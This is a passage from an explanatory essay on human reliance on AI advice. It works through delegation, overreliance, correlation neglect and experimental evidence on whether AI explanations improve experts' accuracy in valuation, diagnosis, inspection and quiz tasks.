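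More delegation is generally a concern for experts who already choose well, because their correct adoption rate has little room to rise. Suppose the expert in Task A is short of time. She accepts the AI's answer without looking in a random half of her cases and chooses as carefully as before in the rest. Her correct adoption rate rises from 0.7 to 0.85, but her wrong adoption rate rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and her accuracy falls from 84.5% to about 81.3%.

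This is halfway between her earlier accuracy and the AI's 78%. In general, handing over a random share of the cases moves accuracy that same share of the way towards the AI's. If she hands over every case, both adoption rates are 1 and the team's accuracy equals the AI's, which is 78% in Task A and 92% in Task B.

Indiscriminate delegation therefore lowers accuracy only if the expert was already more accurate with the AI's advice than the AI would be alone. An expert in Task A who had been ignoring the AI would start from her own accuracy of 77% and could delegate every case without lowering accuracy. The same applies to formal delegation, which Bauer and colleagues observed more often among estate agents when the AI was explainable.

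A firm can check this condition before it adds explanations by giving its experts the AI's advice without them and comparing the experts' accuracy with that of the AI alone. In many published experiments, people with AI advice were less accurate than the AI alone, so delegating more decisions to it, even carelessly, would have raised accuracy. Firms whose experts already use the AI well have the most accuracy to lose from more delegation.

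### Higher accuracy without better judgement

Firms often have no record of what the expert thought before she saw the advice, so they can't calculate the two adoption rates. They may know only how often she follows the AI and how often her final decisions are right. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out what firms can infer from these figures when decisions are yes-or-no. They define "adherence" as the share of all AI recommendations that a person follows, including those she would have agreed with anyway.

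Adherence alone does not determine accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on seven cases out of ten and the expert follows seven of its recommendations. She gets all ten decisions right if the three she overrides are the wrong ones, but only four if the three she overrides are right.

Following the AI too little and following it too much differ in one important respect. To beat the AI, the expert needs more than half of her overrides to correct an error. An AI with 70% accuracy makes 30 errors in 100 cases, so if she overrides 60 or more recommendations, she can't beat it however well she chooses. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 20 overrides. In general, she can't do better than the AI unless

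adherence > 2 × AI accuracy − 100%.

High adherence has no matching limit, short of following everything. An expert who follows 95% of the advice from a 70% AI can still reach 75% if all her overrides correct errors. Schoeffer and colleagues call this an asymmetry between underreliance and overreliance, but they define both terms by totals, so an expert overrelies if her overall adherence is higher than the AI's accuracy. The result concerns the accuracy she could still reach, and it doesn't make accepting wrong advice on a particular flat any less harmful.

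They also give a formula for the problem Bansal and colleagues raised, that people can become more accurate just by copying the AI more. Suppose the expert can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones and follows some of them at random. Her expected accuracy is

(100% − AI accuracy) + (2 × AI accuracy − 100%) × adherence.

If the AI were right 70% of the time, she would be right 50% of the time if she followed half of its recommendations, and 66% of the time if she followed 90% of them. An explanation that only made her follow more recommendations could look like a great success, but her expected accuracy would never exceed the AI's 70%.

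Something close to this happened in a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed. Participants who saw static explanations followed 86% of the recommendations from an AI that was right about 67% of the time, and 61.5% of their decisions were right. According to the formula, about 62.5% would have been right if they had followed the same share at random. They overrode more than twice as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

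*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a similar pattern. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17 points on questions the AI got right and 5 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People improved mainly by adopting good suggestions, which is a benefit, but the result doesn't show that they became better at catching the AI's errors.

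Two kinds of explanation can also produce the same accuracy through opposite behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow a random half of the recommendations from an AI that is 70% accurate, and so are right 50% of the time. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and every override is a mistake. Both raise accuracy to 60%, so a firm that measured only accuracy would rate them equally, even though people in the first case have learned to recognise some good advice and people in the second have mostly stopped deciding for themselves.

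In a small sample, someone who can't judge the AI's advice may still beat the AI by luck. If she follows a random seven of ten recommendations from an AI that is 70% accurate, she has about an 18% chance of beating it. A larger sample doesn't always remove the problem. If she follows a random 95 of 100 recommendations from an AI that is 60% accurate, the chance is about 31%, because the result depends on only five overrides.

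Counting errors can also suggest the wrong remedy. Without explanations, the expert in Task B makes 120 errors. In 66 she gives the same wrong answer as the AI, and in the other 54 she rejects a right answer from the AI. These counts make overreliance look like the bigger problem, but in 60 of the 66 cases she and the AI were both wrong, so she had no right answer to give up, and following the AI more often would raise her accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same contradiction in published experiments.

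They address this by dividing the expert's loss into two parts. They start with her reliance level, the share of disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer. They then work out how well an ideal decision-maker could do at that level by choosing the best cases in which to adopt it. The loss that even this decision-maker would incur comes from adopting too many or too few of the AI's answers, and they call it reliance loss. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from adopting the AI's answer in the wrong cases.

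In Task A, explanations shift the larger source of loss from discrimination to reliance. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the clues in each case are good enough for an ideal decision-maker to choose correctly every time. The framework also allows for weaker clues, which would lower the best possible score. Without explanations, the expert adopts 177 of the AI's answers, close to the ideal 180. Her reliance loss is 3 cases and her discrimination loss is 102. With explanations, she adopts 298, and her reliance loss rises to 118 cases while her discrimination loss falls to 36. The firm would then gain more by getting her to adopt fewer of the AI's answers than by helping her tell good advice from bad.

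### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the expert has chosen between two answers. She may also use the AI's output as further evidence, which makes her more or less sure of her own view. If the AI relied on some of the same evidence she did, she may count that evidence twice. For example, the valuer may remember three nearby sales that make the asking price look fair. If the AI's output is "not overpriced", she may take it as independent confirmation, although it rests largely on the same three sales. Treating two opinions as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect.

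*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much accuracy people lose by delegating more to AI. In its model, a question has two equally likely answers, and the evidence consists of separate, equally informative cues, any of which can mislead. The expert's capability, H, and the AI's, A, are proportional to the number of cues each has. Working alone, the expert is right with probability Φ(√(H/2)) and the AI with probability Φ(√(A/2)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

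If the information overlap, λ, is 0.9, only a tenth of the AI's cues are new to the expert.

The expert and the AI each add up their cues into a score that measures how strongly they favour one answer. The expert multiplies the AI's score by her trust, t, adds the result to her own score and picks the answer that the total favours. Trust here means only the weight she gives the AI, whatever she feels about it. With full trust, t = 1, she weighs the AI's evidence exactly as she should if none of it were shared. If she ignores the overlap completely, her accuracy is

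Φ( (H + tA) / √(2 × (H + t × (t + 2λ) × A)) ).

The overlap appears only in the denominator, so more overlap always means lower accuracy.

An expert with capability 1 is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an AI with capability 0.5 is right 69.1% of the time. If the expert trusts the AI fully and there is no overlap, the expression in the outer brackets is 1.5/√3 = 0.866, and she is right 80.7% of the time. With an overlap of 0.9, the expression is 1.5/√4.8 = 0.685, and she is right 75.3% of the time, slightly less often than without the AI.

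For example, if the expert has 20 cues and the AI has 10, with no overlap, the AI's score gives her 10 new cues. With an overlap of 0.9, it gives her one new cue and nine she already has. She counts those nine twice, so if several of them are misleading, they mislead her twice as much.

She could avoid the loss by giving the AI's score a little under a fifth of the weight she gives her own. This is the best possible weighting at an overlap of 0.9, and it would make her right about 76.1% of the time, which is almost no better than she would do without the AI.

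### Where advice helps and where it hurts

Kong and colleagues compare the expert alone, the AI alone and the expert with advice, and divide all possible combinations of AI capability and overlap into regions according to which is most accurate. They call the region "impairment" if it is the expert alone, "automation" if it is the AI alone and "complementarity" if it is the expert with advice. For the 76% expert with full trust and complete neglect of the overlap, their formulas give these boundaries for the AI's accuracy:

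| Overlap | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | always | never |
| 0.5 | never | below 82% | above 82% |
| 0.75 | below 69% | 69% to 78% | above 78% |
| 0.9 | below 74% | 74% to 77% | above 77% |

As the overlap grows, the range of AI accuracy in which the expert should decide with advice narrows from both ends. At an overlap of 0.9, the firm should withhold advice from an AI with 70% accuracy and let an AI with 80% accuracy decide alone.

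If the expert combined the two scores correctly, she would never do worse with advice than either party alone. Impairment and automation both occur because she neglects the overlap, not because she lacks useful information.

A more accurate AI can also make her less accurate. At an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, her accuracy falls from 76.0% to about 75.1% as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to about 65%, because the AI gives her more evidence to count twice. Her accuracy starts to recover once the AI's accuracy rises above that level. These losses are small, though. With full trust, double counting never lowers this expert's accuracy by more than about 1.3 percentage points compared with working alone, even if the AI has no new evidence.

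Lower trust protects her somewhat, because impairment is possible only if the overlap is greater than 1 − t/2. That threshold is 0.5 at full trust and 0.75 if she gives the AI half the weight. But with lower trust she also uses a strong AI less, so the AI alone overtakes her sooner.

Buying a larger AI may not reduce the overlap. Suppose a valuer knows 40% of all the cues about local flats. If an AI learns cues at random from the same pool, she will already know 40% of them on average, whether it learns ten or a thousand. To lower the overlap, the firm would need an AI that draws on different evidence, such as one trained to predict what the valuers tend to miss.

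### Too little weight on the AI in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a data set that Chang and colleagues published in 2025. It covers 643 online workers, who each answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis used only cases in which a worker answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a definite answer from the AI and answered again. This left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

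These workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with the AI, but they gave its evidence about 28.5% of the optimal weight (95% confidence interval 25% to 32%). This underreliance hurt their accuracy most with the stronger model. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. They were right in 51 cases where the model was wrong, but wrong in 89 where it was right. Workers with Llama scored 79.5%, against 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

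Workers gave the AI about a quarter of the optimal weight, but they still adopted GPT-4o's answer in about 70% of disagreements. The researchers simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule picked GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy to 87.7%.

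With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could judge the AI's reasoning in each response, which the rule couldn't. If so, people can contribute even when a summary of their confidence makes them seem unnecessary.

The estimate of a quarter may exaggerate how unreasonable the workers were, since some of their caution may have been sensible. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered a question correctly in up to 50 attempts. A worker saw only one conversation and could not have known that the AI would get the same question right every time.

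ChatBench also provides little evidence about double counting. The researchers' preferred estimates put the overlap at only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, but a different method gave 0.48 and 0.37, so the figures are rough. At the level of trust the researchers found, the model predicts impairment only when the overlap is above about 0.86. The data rule out complete neglect of the overlap, but they don't show how well the workers allowed for it. The workers were also not specialists with private information, so their underreliance doesn't show that the valuer would underrely on the AI. It is still a good reason to measure whether she relies on the AI too much or too little before trying to change how much she trusts it.

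### Harm at high overlap and at high complementarity

The two lines of argument seem to conflict. In Kong and colleagues' model, advice does harm when the overlap is high, but in the argument about delegation, explanations do most harm when complementarity is high, which usually means low overlap. In the worked case with the 76% expert and the 69% AI, a four-group count would give a complementarity potential of about 17 points with no overlap and about 8 points with an overlap of 0.9.

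The two arguments concern different errors, and varying the expert's trust in the same model shows both errors. The more weight she gives the AI, the less her own evidence counts, until at full delegation she ignores it altogether. The figures below come from the accuracy formula and are for an expert who neglects the overlap throughout.

| Weight on the AI's evidence | Accuracy with overlap 0 | Accuracy with overlap 0.9 |
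|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 75.9% |
| 1 | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Only the AI counts | 69.1% | 69.1% |

With a weight of 1, the expert uses all of her own evidence. Her only possible mistake is to count some of it twice, which lowers her accuracy by 0.7 points at an overlap of 0.9 and has no effect at an overlap of 0.

Moving down the table from a weight of 1, she uses less and less of what only she knows. Accuracy falls more where the combination was working well. Full delegation loses 11.6 points with no overlap and 6.2 points with an overlap of 0.9. If explanations raise delegation, the cases with little shared evidence are therefore the most worrying, which is consistent with the argument from Task A.

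Amin and colleagues describe how a doctor could make either error. She may add a test result to an AI recommendation that already accounts for it, or she may trust the recommendation so much that she discounts what she knows about the patient.

Both errors can arise in the same job, because the overlap measures only how much of the AI's evidence the expert has, and it can be high even when the AI lacks much of hers. In the example with 20 and 10 cues, she has nine of the AI's ten cues and eleven that it lacks. Similarly, the valuer may know most of the sales behind the AI's estimate and also have smelled the damp. She should then give the estimate little weight as confirmation of what she remembers about prices, and none as evidence that the flat is dry.

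## What explanations have done to delegation and accuracy in experiments

Tasks A and B used invented adoption rates. Only experiments can show whether real explanations make experts hand over more cases to the AI or defer to it more often, and how that affects accuracy. In the experiments below, everyone could use the AI, but only some people saw explanations. Unless another baseline is mentioned, "better" and "worse" mean compared with using the same AI without explanations.

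### Estate agents who could hand over a valuation

In *Please take over*, Bauer and colleagues found that estate agents delegated more valuations to an AI when it came with explanations, but the effect depended on how well the agents knew the field. Those with extensive knowledge generally delegated more and put in less effort. Those with limited knowledge did so only when the explanations matched their beliefs about how an apartment's features affect its listing price. This second group seems to have trusted the AI because it agreed with them, which is a poor reason to trust it if those beliefs were wrong.

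The study treats delegation as a transfer of control. Bauer and colleagues cite an economic model of organisations by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which separates formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A manager who knows little about a matter may keep the right to decide but approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. Similarly, a valuer who signs every AI output without reading it keeps formal authority but gives the AI real authority, while one who sends a flat to automatic valuation gives up both.

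These results show that delegation increased, but they don't show that decisions got worse. The most knowledgeable agents were generally the readiest to delegate, which would reduce accuracy only if they delegated apartments that they would have valued more accurately than the AI.

Explanations also don't always increase delegation. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants chose between an AI's prediction of a house price and their own. Some had seen counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a different price. People who saw counterfactuals with ranges of values chose the AI significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. Counterfactuals with single values made no significant difference, and neither did feature weights. None of the explanations made a significant difference in the half of the trials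 where participants could see only seven of the house's ten features.

### Delegating more and choosing better

In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) measured errors as well as delegation. Each of the 149 estate agents was given four apartments and, for each one, either predicted the listing price or permanently delegated the prediction to the AI without seeing its figure. The agents also had to price the apartments they delegated, so nobody could save time by delegating, but those prices didn't count towards a bonus.

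Before starting, some agents saw charts of how each feature affected the AI's predictions in general, with three worked examples, but no explanations for the four apartments themselves. The figures below are for the three apartments whose details the agents saw before deciding whether to delegate.

| | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Apartments handed over | 41% | 54% |
| Agents' confidence in their own predictions | 54.2% | 43.7% |
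| Agents' predictions within 10% of the listing price | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Average error on apartments they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on apartments they handed over | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

Without explanations, the agents expected to be right about half the time but were right about one time in nine. The explanations lowered their confidence to a more realistic level, but the small improvement in their own price predictions could easily be chance.

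Some of the gain came from delegating more apartments to the AI. If the average errors on kept and delegated apartments had stayed the same while delegation rose from 41% to 54%, the overall error would have fallen by about €45,000, but it fell by about €151,000. Von Zahn and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better choices about which apartments to delegate.

The fourth apartment is a check on this, because the agents had to decide whether to delegate it before they saw any details. Explanations made no difference to their errors on apartments they had chosen to keep before seeing the details. This fits the view that they hadn't learned to price better.

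The same comparison suggests that agents without explanations chose poorly which apartments to keep. Their errors on those apartments were about €139,000 larger when they saw the details before deciding than when they didn't. For agents with explanations, seeing the details first made the errors about €35,000 smaller. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that explanations mostly stopped agents from keeping apartments they would have misjudged badly.

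The AI would have had an average error of €113,524 if it had priced every apartment, so even the agents with explanations did about €70,000 worse than the AI alone. Assigning each apartment to the agent or the AI, whichever was closer, would have cut the error to €92,450. The complementarity potential was therefore about €21,000, and the agents realised none of it. Because that potential was so small and the AI was so much more accurate, almost any increase in delegation would have reduced the error.

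(*Please take over* and this experiment have three researchers in common and use very similar tasks. They may rest partly on the same data, so it is safer not to count them as two independent findings that explanations increase delegation.)

In a second experiment, people who worked in finance or insurance judged whether borrowers had repaid loans from private lenders. The researchers kept the data of 152 participants, who each received 30 loans and could again hand any of them to the AI unseen. With explanations, participants handed over 59.1% of the loans, compared with 53.5% without them, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

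Here the AI's advantage accounts for less of the gain. In an earlier test without AI, people were right on about 56% of these loans, and the AI was right on less than 70%. Handing over another 5.6% of the loans at random would have raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so most of the 2.8-point gain would have to come from better choices. Delegation increased significantly only for loans that people tended to get wrong, which is how explanations should work when people and AI complement each other.

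### Why a drop in confidence can be a problem

These explanations worked by reducing participants' confidence. In the loan experiment, this happened mainly among people who felt that the AI judged loans differently than they did. People who thought that the AI's reasoning was like theirs hardly changed their confidence. Participants in both experiments had started out overconfident, so their confidence needed to fall.

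But confidence also fell on the loans that people were good at. People were right on about 80% of those loans in the earlier test, but participants with no explanations put their chance of being right at only 69.8%. With explanations, this fell to 66.2%. Von Zahn and colleagues warn that some experts may come to undervalue their own abilities and hand over cases they are well suited to judge.

The risk seems greater for the valuer who has visited the flat. If the AI has no data on damp, an overview of how it estimates prices will show a method that differs from hers because she takes damp into account. She could conclude that her method is unreliable, when she actually has information the AI lacks. Neither experiment tested this, because the participants had the same facts as the AI.

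People responded differently to explanations of individual predictions in an earlier study, *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023). According to von Zahn and colleagues, people in that study revised their understanding of a task only when the explanations confirmed what they already believed. Von Zahn and colleagues also cite the study as an example of explanations lowering performance. They suggest that an overview of the AI's logic may better show people what they have overlooked, although the two studies also differed in whether people handed over the task or received advice.

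### Medical students with and without written reasons

When people receive advice but make the final decision themselves, an explanation may make wrong advice more convincing, as well as correct advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Transparency Paradox* with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years. Each student diagnosed 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 diagnoses. For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again.

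The AI was right in 73.4% of cases. Some students saw only its advice, and others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that students gave to the right diagnosis, so a student who moved from 60% to 90% on the right answer became more accurate without changing her diagnosis.

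When the AI was right, explanations raised this probability from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%. These are changes of +6.3 and −4.9 points. The abstract gives smaller changes of +4.3 and −4.6, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

overall change = (AI accuracy × gain when it is right) − ((1 − AI accuracy) × loss when it is wrong).

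| AI accuracy | Overall change using +6.3 and −4.9 | Overall change using +4.3 and −4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 points | +3.4 points |
| 73.4% | +3.3 points | +1.9 points |
| 60% | +1.8 points | +0.7 points |
| 50% | +0.7 points | −0.2 points |
| 40% | −0.4 points | −1.0 points |

In the experiment, explanations therefore did more good than harm. They would lower average accuracy if the AI were right less than 44% of the time, going by the first pair of figures, or less than 52%, going by the second. This assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same at every level of AI accuracy, but students might well trust an AI less if they knew it was often wrong.

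The average also doesn't show where the harm occurred. Khanna and colleagues split the results by whether the student's first diagnosis was right, which gives the same four groups as in Tasks A and B. They don't state the size of each group, so the shares below are rough estimates from the averages.

| | Share of cases | Probability on the right diagnosis, no explanation | With explanation | Change |
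|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Only the AI right | 29% | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| Only the student right | 8% | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Both wrong | 18% | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

Nearly all of the benefit of explanations came from cases where only the AI was right, and most of the harm came from cases where only the student was right. The two effects were almost equally large per case, but explanations helped on balance because cases where only the AI was right were more than three times as common. The complementarity potential was about 8 points.

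If explanations had the same effect on each group in other tasks, they would raise accuracy by about 2.6 points in Task B. The gain would be only about 0.3 points in Task A, where complementarity is high, because cases where only the expert is right are almost as common there as cases where only the AI is right.

The wrong advice lowered students' confidence in the right diagnosis more than the explanations did. In cases where only the student was right, students first gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 79.9%. After they saw wrong advice without an explanation, this fell 44 points, to 35.7%. Adding an explanation lowered it by another 14 points, so removing the explanations would still leave most of the drop.

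### How much the students trusted the AI

Some movement towards the AI was reasonable, since it was right far more often than the students. To work out how much was too much, Khanna and colleagues compared the students with someone who updates by Bayes' rule. If the AI recommends a diagnosis to which the student first gave probability p, and the AI's accuracy is μ, the new probability should be

pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4).

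The formula contains a 4 because it spreads the AI's errors evenly over the other four diagnoses. A student who gave the recommended diagnosis a 5% chance should raise it to about 36% if the AI is right 73% of the time. The researchers also used the formula to work out, from each student's first and second answers, how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the change.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
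|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| When the AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

All four averages are above the true accuracy of about 73%, so the students relied on the AI somewhat too much even without explanations. They responded more strongly to right advice than to wrong advice, but explanations barely widened the difference, from about 8 points to 9. Explanations mainly changed how much weight the students gave to advice, whether right or wrong.

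These students' first diagnoses were right only a little over half the time. Experienced doctors might be less likely to change their diagnoses, but they would also start with more correct ones that they could wrongly abandon.

### Trust and responsibility in car valuations

Matschak and colleagues studied why people who see explanations follow wrong advice. Their 200 online participants each judged whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Of these, 102 also saw which features had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't learn how accurate the AI was from their results.

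After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent and competent they thought the AI was, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. Those who had seen explanations rated it as more transparent. The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency was related to wrong adoptions.

| Link between perceived transparency and wrong adoptions | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
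| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and assigned it the same responsibility, those who found it more transparent adopted fewer of its wrong answers. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and assign it more responsibility, and both were associated with adopting more wrong answers. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent adopted more of its wrong answers. Neither trust nor responsibility was significantly related to adopting its right answers.

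The experiment doesn't establish that explanations cause wrong adoptions. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the feeling of transparency. The correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong adoptions was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra wrong adoptions per person over 12 cars, a difference small enough to be chance. People who saw explanations also made slightly more right adoptions, by less than 0.1 per person.

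Another problem is that participants rated the AI after they had finished, so someone who had often adopted its answers might have called it competent or responsible to make sense of what they had done. Trust and responsibility are plausible reasons for overreliance, and a firm could reasonably watch for both. To show that they cause overreliance, an experiment would have to change them directly, for example by telling some participants that they will have to defend their decisions.

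Across both groups, participants adopted wrong advice an average of 1.0 times and right advice 0.6 times, so their final answers were slightly worse than the first answers they gave alone. This result reflects advice that was no better than a coin flip. A firm is unlikely to buy such a system, but it might have one that performs this badly on a particular kind of case.

### Factory workers and radiologists

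The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Participants did tasks from their own line of work. In the first experiment, the workers of one shift at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, making 9,600 judgements in total. In the second, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

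All participants saw a score from the AI. One of the two conditions added a heatmap, which highlighted the parts of the image that most affected the score. The researchers reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of defects or lesions that people found, and the share of sound products or healthy patients that they cleared. They also reported the first rate, so readers can calculate the second.

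| | AI alone | People with AI score | People with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Sound products cleared | 98.3% | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, factory | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Lesions found | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Healthy X-rays cleared | 93.0% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, X-rays | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

In both experiments, people with only the score did worse than the AI alone, while people with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone. The heatmaps didn't measurably slow anyone down. With or without them, the workers took about five seconds per image and the radiologists about eleven.

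In the factory experiment, workers with heatmaps followed 98.6% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 93.5% for workers without them, and overruled 96.9% of its wrong ones, compared with 86.4%. Both changes raised accuracy, and the second is evidence against the idea that explanations just make people agree more. The sample was small (9,600 judgements at 200 per worker implies 48 people), but the difference between the groups was large.

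The radiologists behaved more like the medical students. With heatmaps, they followed more of the AI's right predictions (82.1%, compared with 72.4% without them) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). Accuracy rose because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. If both changes stayed the same, heatmaps would lower accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 42% of the time, which is close to the lower of the two thresholds for the medical students.

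One likely reason for the difference is that factory workers could check the explanation more easily than radiologists could. The workers had a picture of a faultless product next to the one under inspection, so if the heatmap highlighted a component, they could compare the two and see whether something was missing. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of wrong predictions, and people can often recognise those on sight. A radiologist who looks at the area the heatmap highlights still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

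### How complementary were those tasks?

Neither experiment had people work without AI, so the sizes of the four groups are unknown. The factory workers could clearly correct most of the AI's errors, since they overruled 86% of them even without heatmaps. But the AI made few errors, so no combination of worker and AI could beat it by more than about 4 points of balanced accuracy. Workers with heatmaps beat it by 0.7 points. Most of the improvement with heatmaps came from workers no longer doing worse than the AI.

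The X-rays left more room for a gain, and the errors there looked complementary. The AI missed 29% of the lesions and rarely raised a false alarm, while the radiologists missed about 10% and flagged many healthy patients. Part of this difference may come from how cautious each was rather than from different abilities. A radiologist who flags every doubtful shadow will find more lesions and raise more false alarms, and so would the AI if the hospital set it to flag images on weaker signs of a lesion. The complementarity could therefore be much smaller than it appears in the table.

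Still, the radiologists with heatmaps correctly cleared about 9 percentage points more of the healthy patients and found as many lesions as before. They gained from the AI's strength in recognizing healthy patients and kept their own advantage in finding lesions. Although they accepted more wrong predictions, this result doesn't fit a simple rule that explanations do harm wherever people have something to add.

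### Could the number of cases cause overreliance?

The four experiments on advice don't show the pattern expected if judging one case after another exaggerated overreliance. That concern is reasonable, because a participant who grows tired or bored may stop checking, though she would look carefully at a single important case.

| Cases per person | Task | Effect of explanations on following wrong advice |
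|---|---|---|
| 12 | Car prices | Slightly more, possibly by chance |
| 15 | Diagnoses | More |
| 50 | Chest X-rays | More |
| 200 | Electronic products | Less |

The experiment with the longest series of cases showed the clearest improvement, while people already followed wrong advice too often in a series of 15. Long series evidently aren't necessary for overreliance and don't always produce it, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to establish whether length affects it.

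People with and without explanations also judged the same number of cases within each experiment, so fatigue alone would affect both groups and can't explain a difference between them. It could still make that difference larger if tired people use an explanation as an excuse to stop checking. Researchers could test this by comparing the effect of explanations in the first and last cases of a long series. A long series may also be the more realistic test for a firm, because valuers often have many flats to assess in a row.

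### How directly experiments have tested the full claim

The claim is that explanations increase delegation and that this does most harm where complementarity is high. A direct test would vary both whether people see explanations and whether their task has high or low complementarity. These experiments all varied the explanations, but none deliberately varied the complementarity of the task.

Only two of the experiments give enough figures to estimate the potential for people and AI to complement each other. In the apartment experiment, this potential was about a fifth of the AI's error, and explanations led to more delegation and better results. In the medical experiment, it was about 8 points, and explanations raised accuracy a little on average. Matschak and colleagues recorded people's first answers but used them to count changes of mind, and Senoner and colleagues had no first answers.

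The medical experiment comes closest to testing the second half of the claim. Explanations lowered accuracy most in cases that only the student would have got right, and a task with high complementarity has many of these. But such a task usually also has many cases that only the AI gets right, and in those the explanations raised accuracy by just as much. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that persuasive explanations do net harm when the expert loses more right answers because of them than she gains. This is most likely when she is better than the AI or already uses its advice well.

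Researchers may be able to use existing data to test whether explanations do more harm when people and AI complement each other more. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes a dataset of house-price judgements that Guo and colleagues released in 2025. In it, 437 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses alone, then revised their estimates with help from one of two AI models. Some saw no explanation, some saw SHAP feature weights, and some saw SHAP combined with another method. The data include people's first estimates, the AI's predictions and the sale prices, so researchers could measure complementarity for each model and compare the effects of explanations.

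Even that wouldn't reproduce the valuer's situation. In the experiments with explanations, people and AI mostly worked from the same facts or the same image. In Hemmer and colleagues' photograph experiment, people had information that the AI lacked, but they saw no explanations. A test of the claim about the flat with damp would need to give people both explanations and information that the AI lacks.

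## Choosing what to show the expert

After buying an AI system, a firm still has to choose how much of its output the valuer sees. For the flat with damp, it could show her nothing unless she asks. It could show the recommendation alone ("not overpriced"), perhaps with a confidence figure such as 85%. It could add a full explanation, such as a bar chart or a written rationale. Or it could leave out the recommendation and only point to something that deserves attention, for example that similar flats nearby have sold at very different prices. (The firm can combine any of these with an overview of the AI's logic before work starts, like the one von Zahn and colleagues gave estate agents.)

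### Advice only on request

If the valuer has to ask for the AI's advice, she can form her own view first and ask only about flats she finds difficult. This fails if she asks about every flat, and people seem to ask nearly every time.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, with 843 people, those who had access to the AI saw its answer only if they asked. In another, with 853 people, it appeared automatically. Some participants in each experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

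| | Declined, advice on request | Right, advice on request | Declined, advice automatic | Right, advice automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 35% | 27% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 39% | 27% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 7% | 14% |

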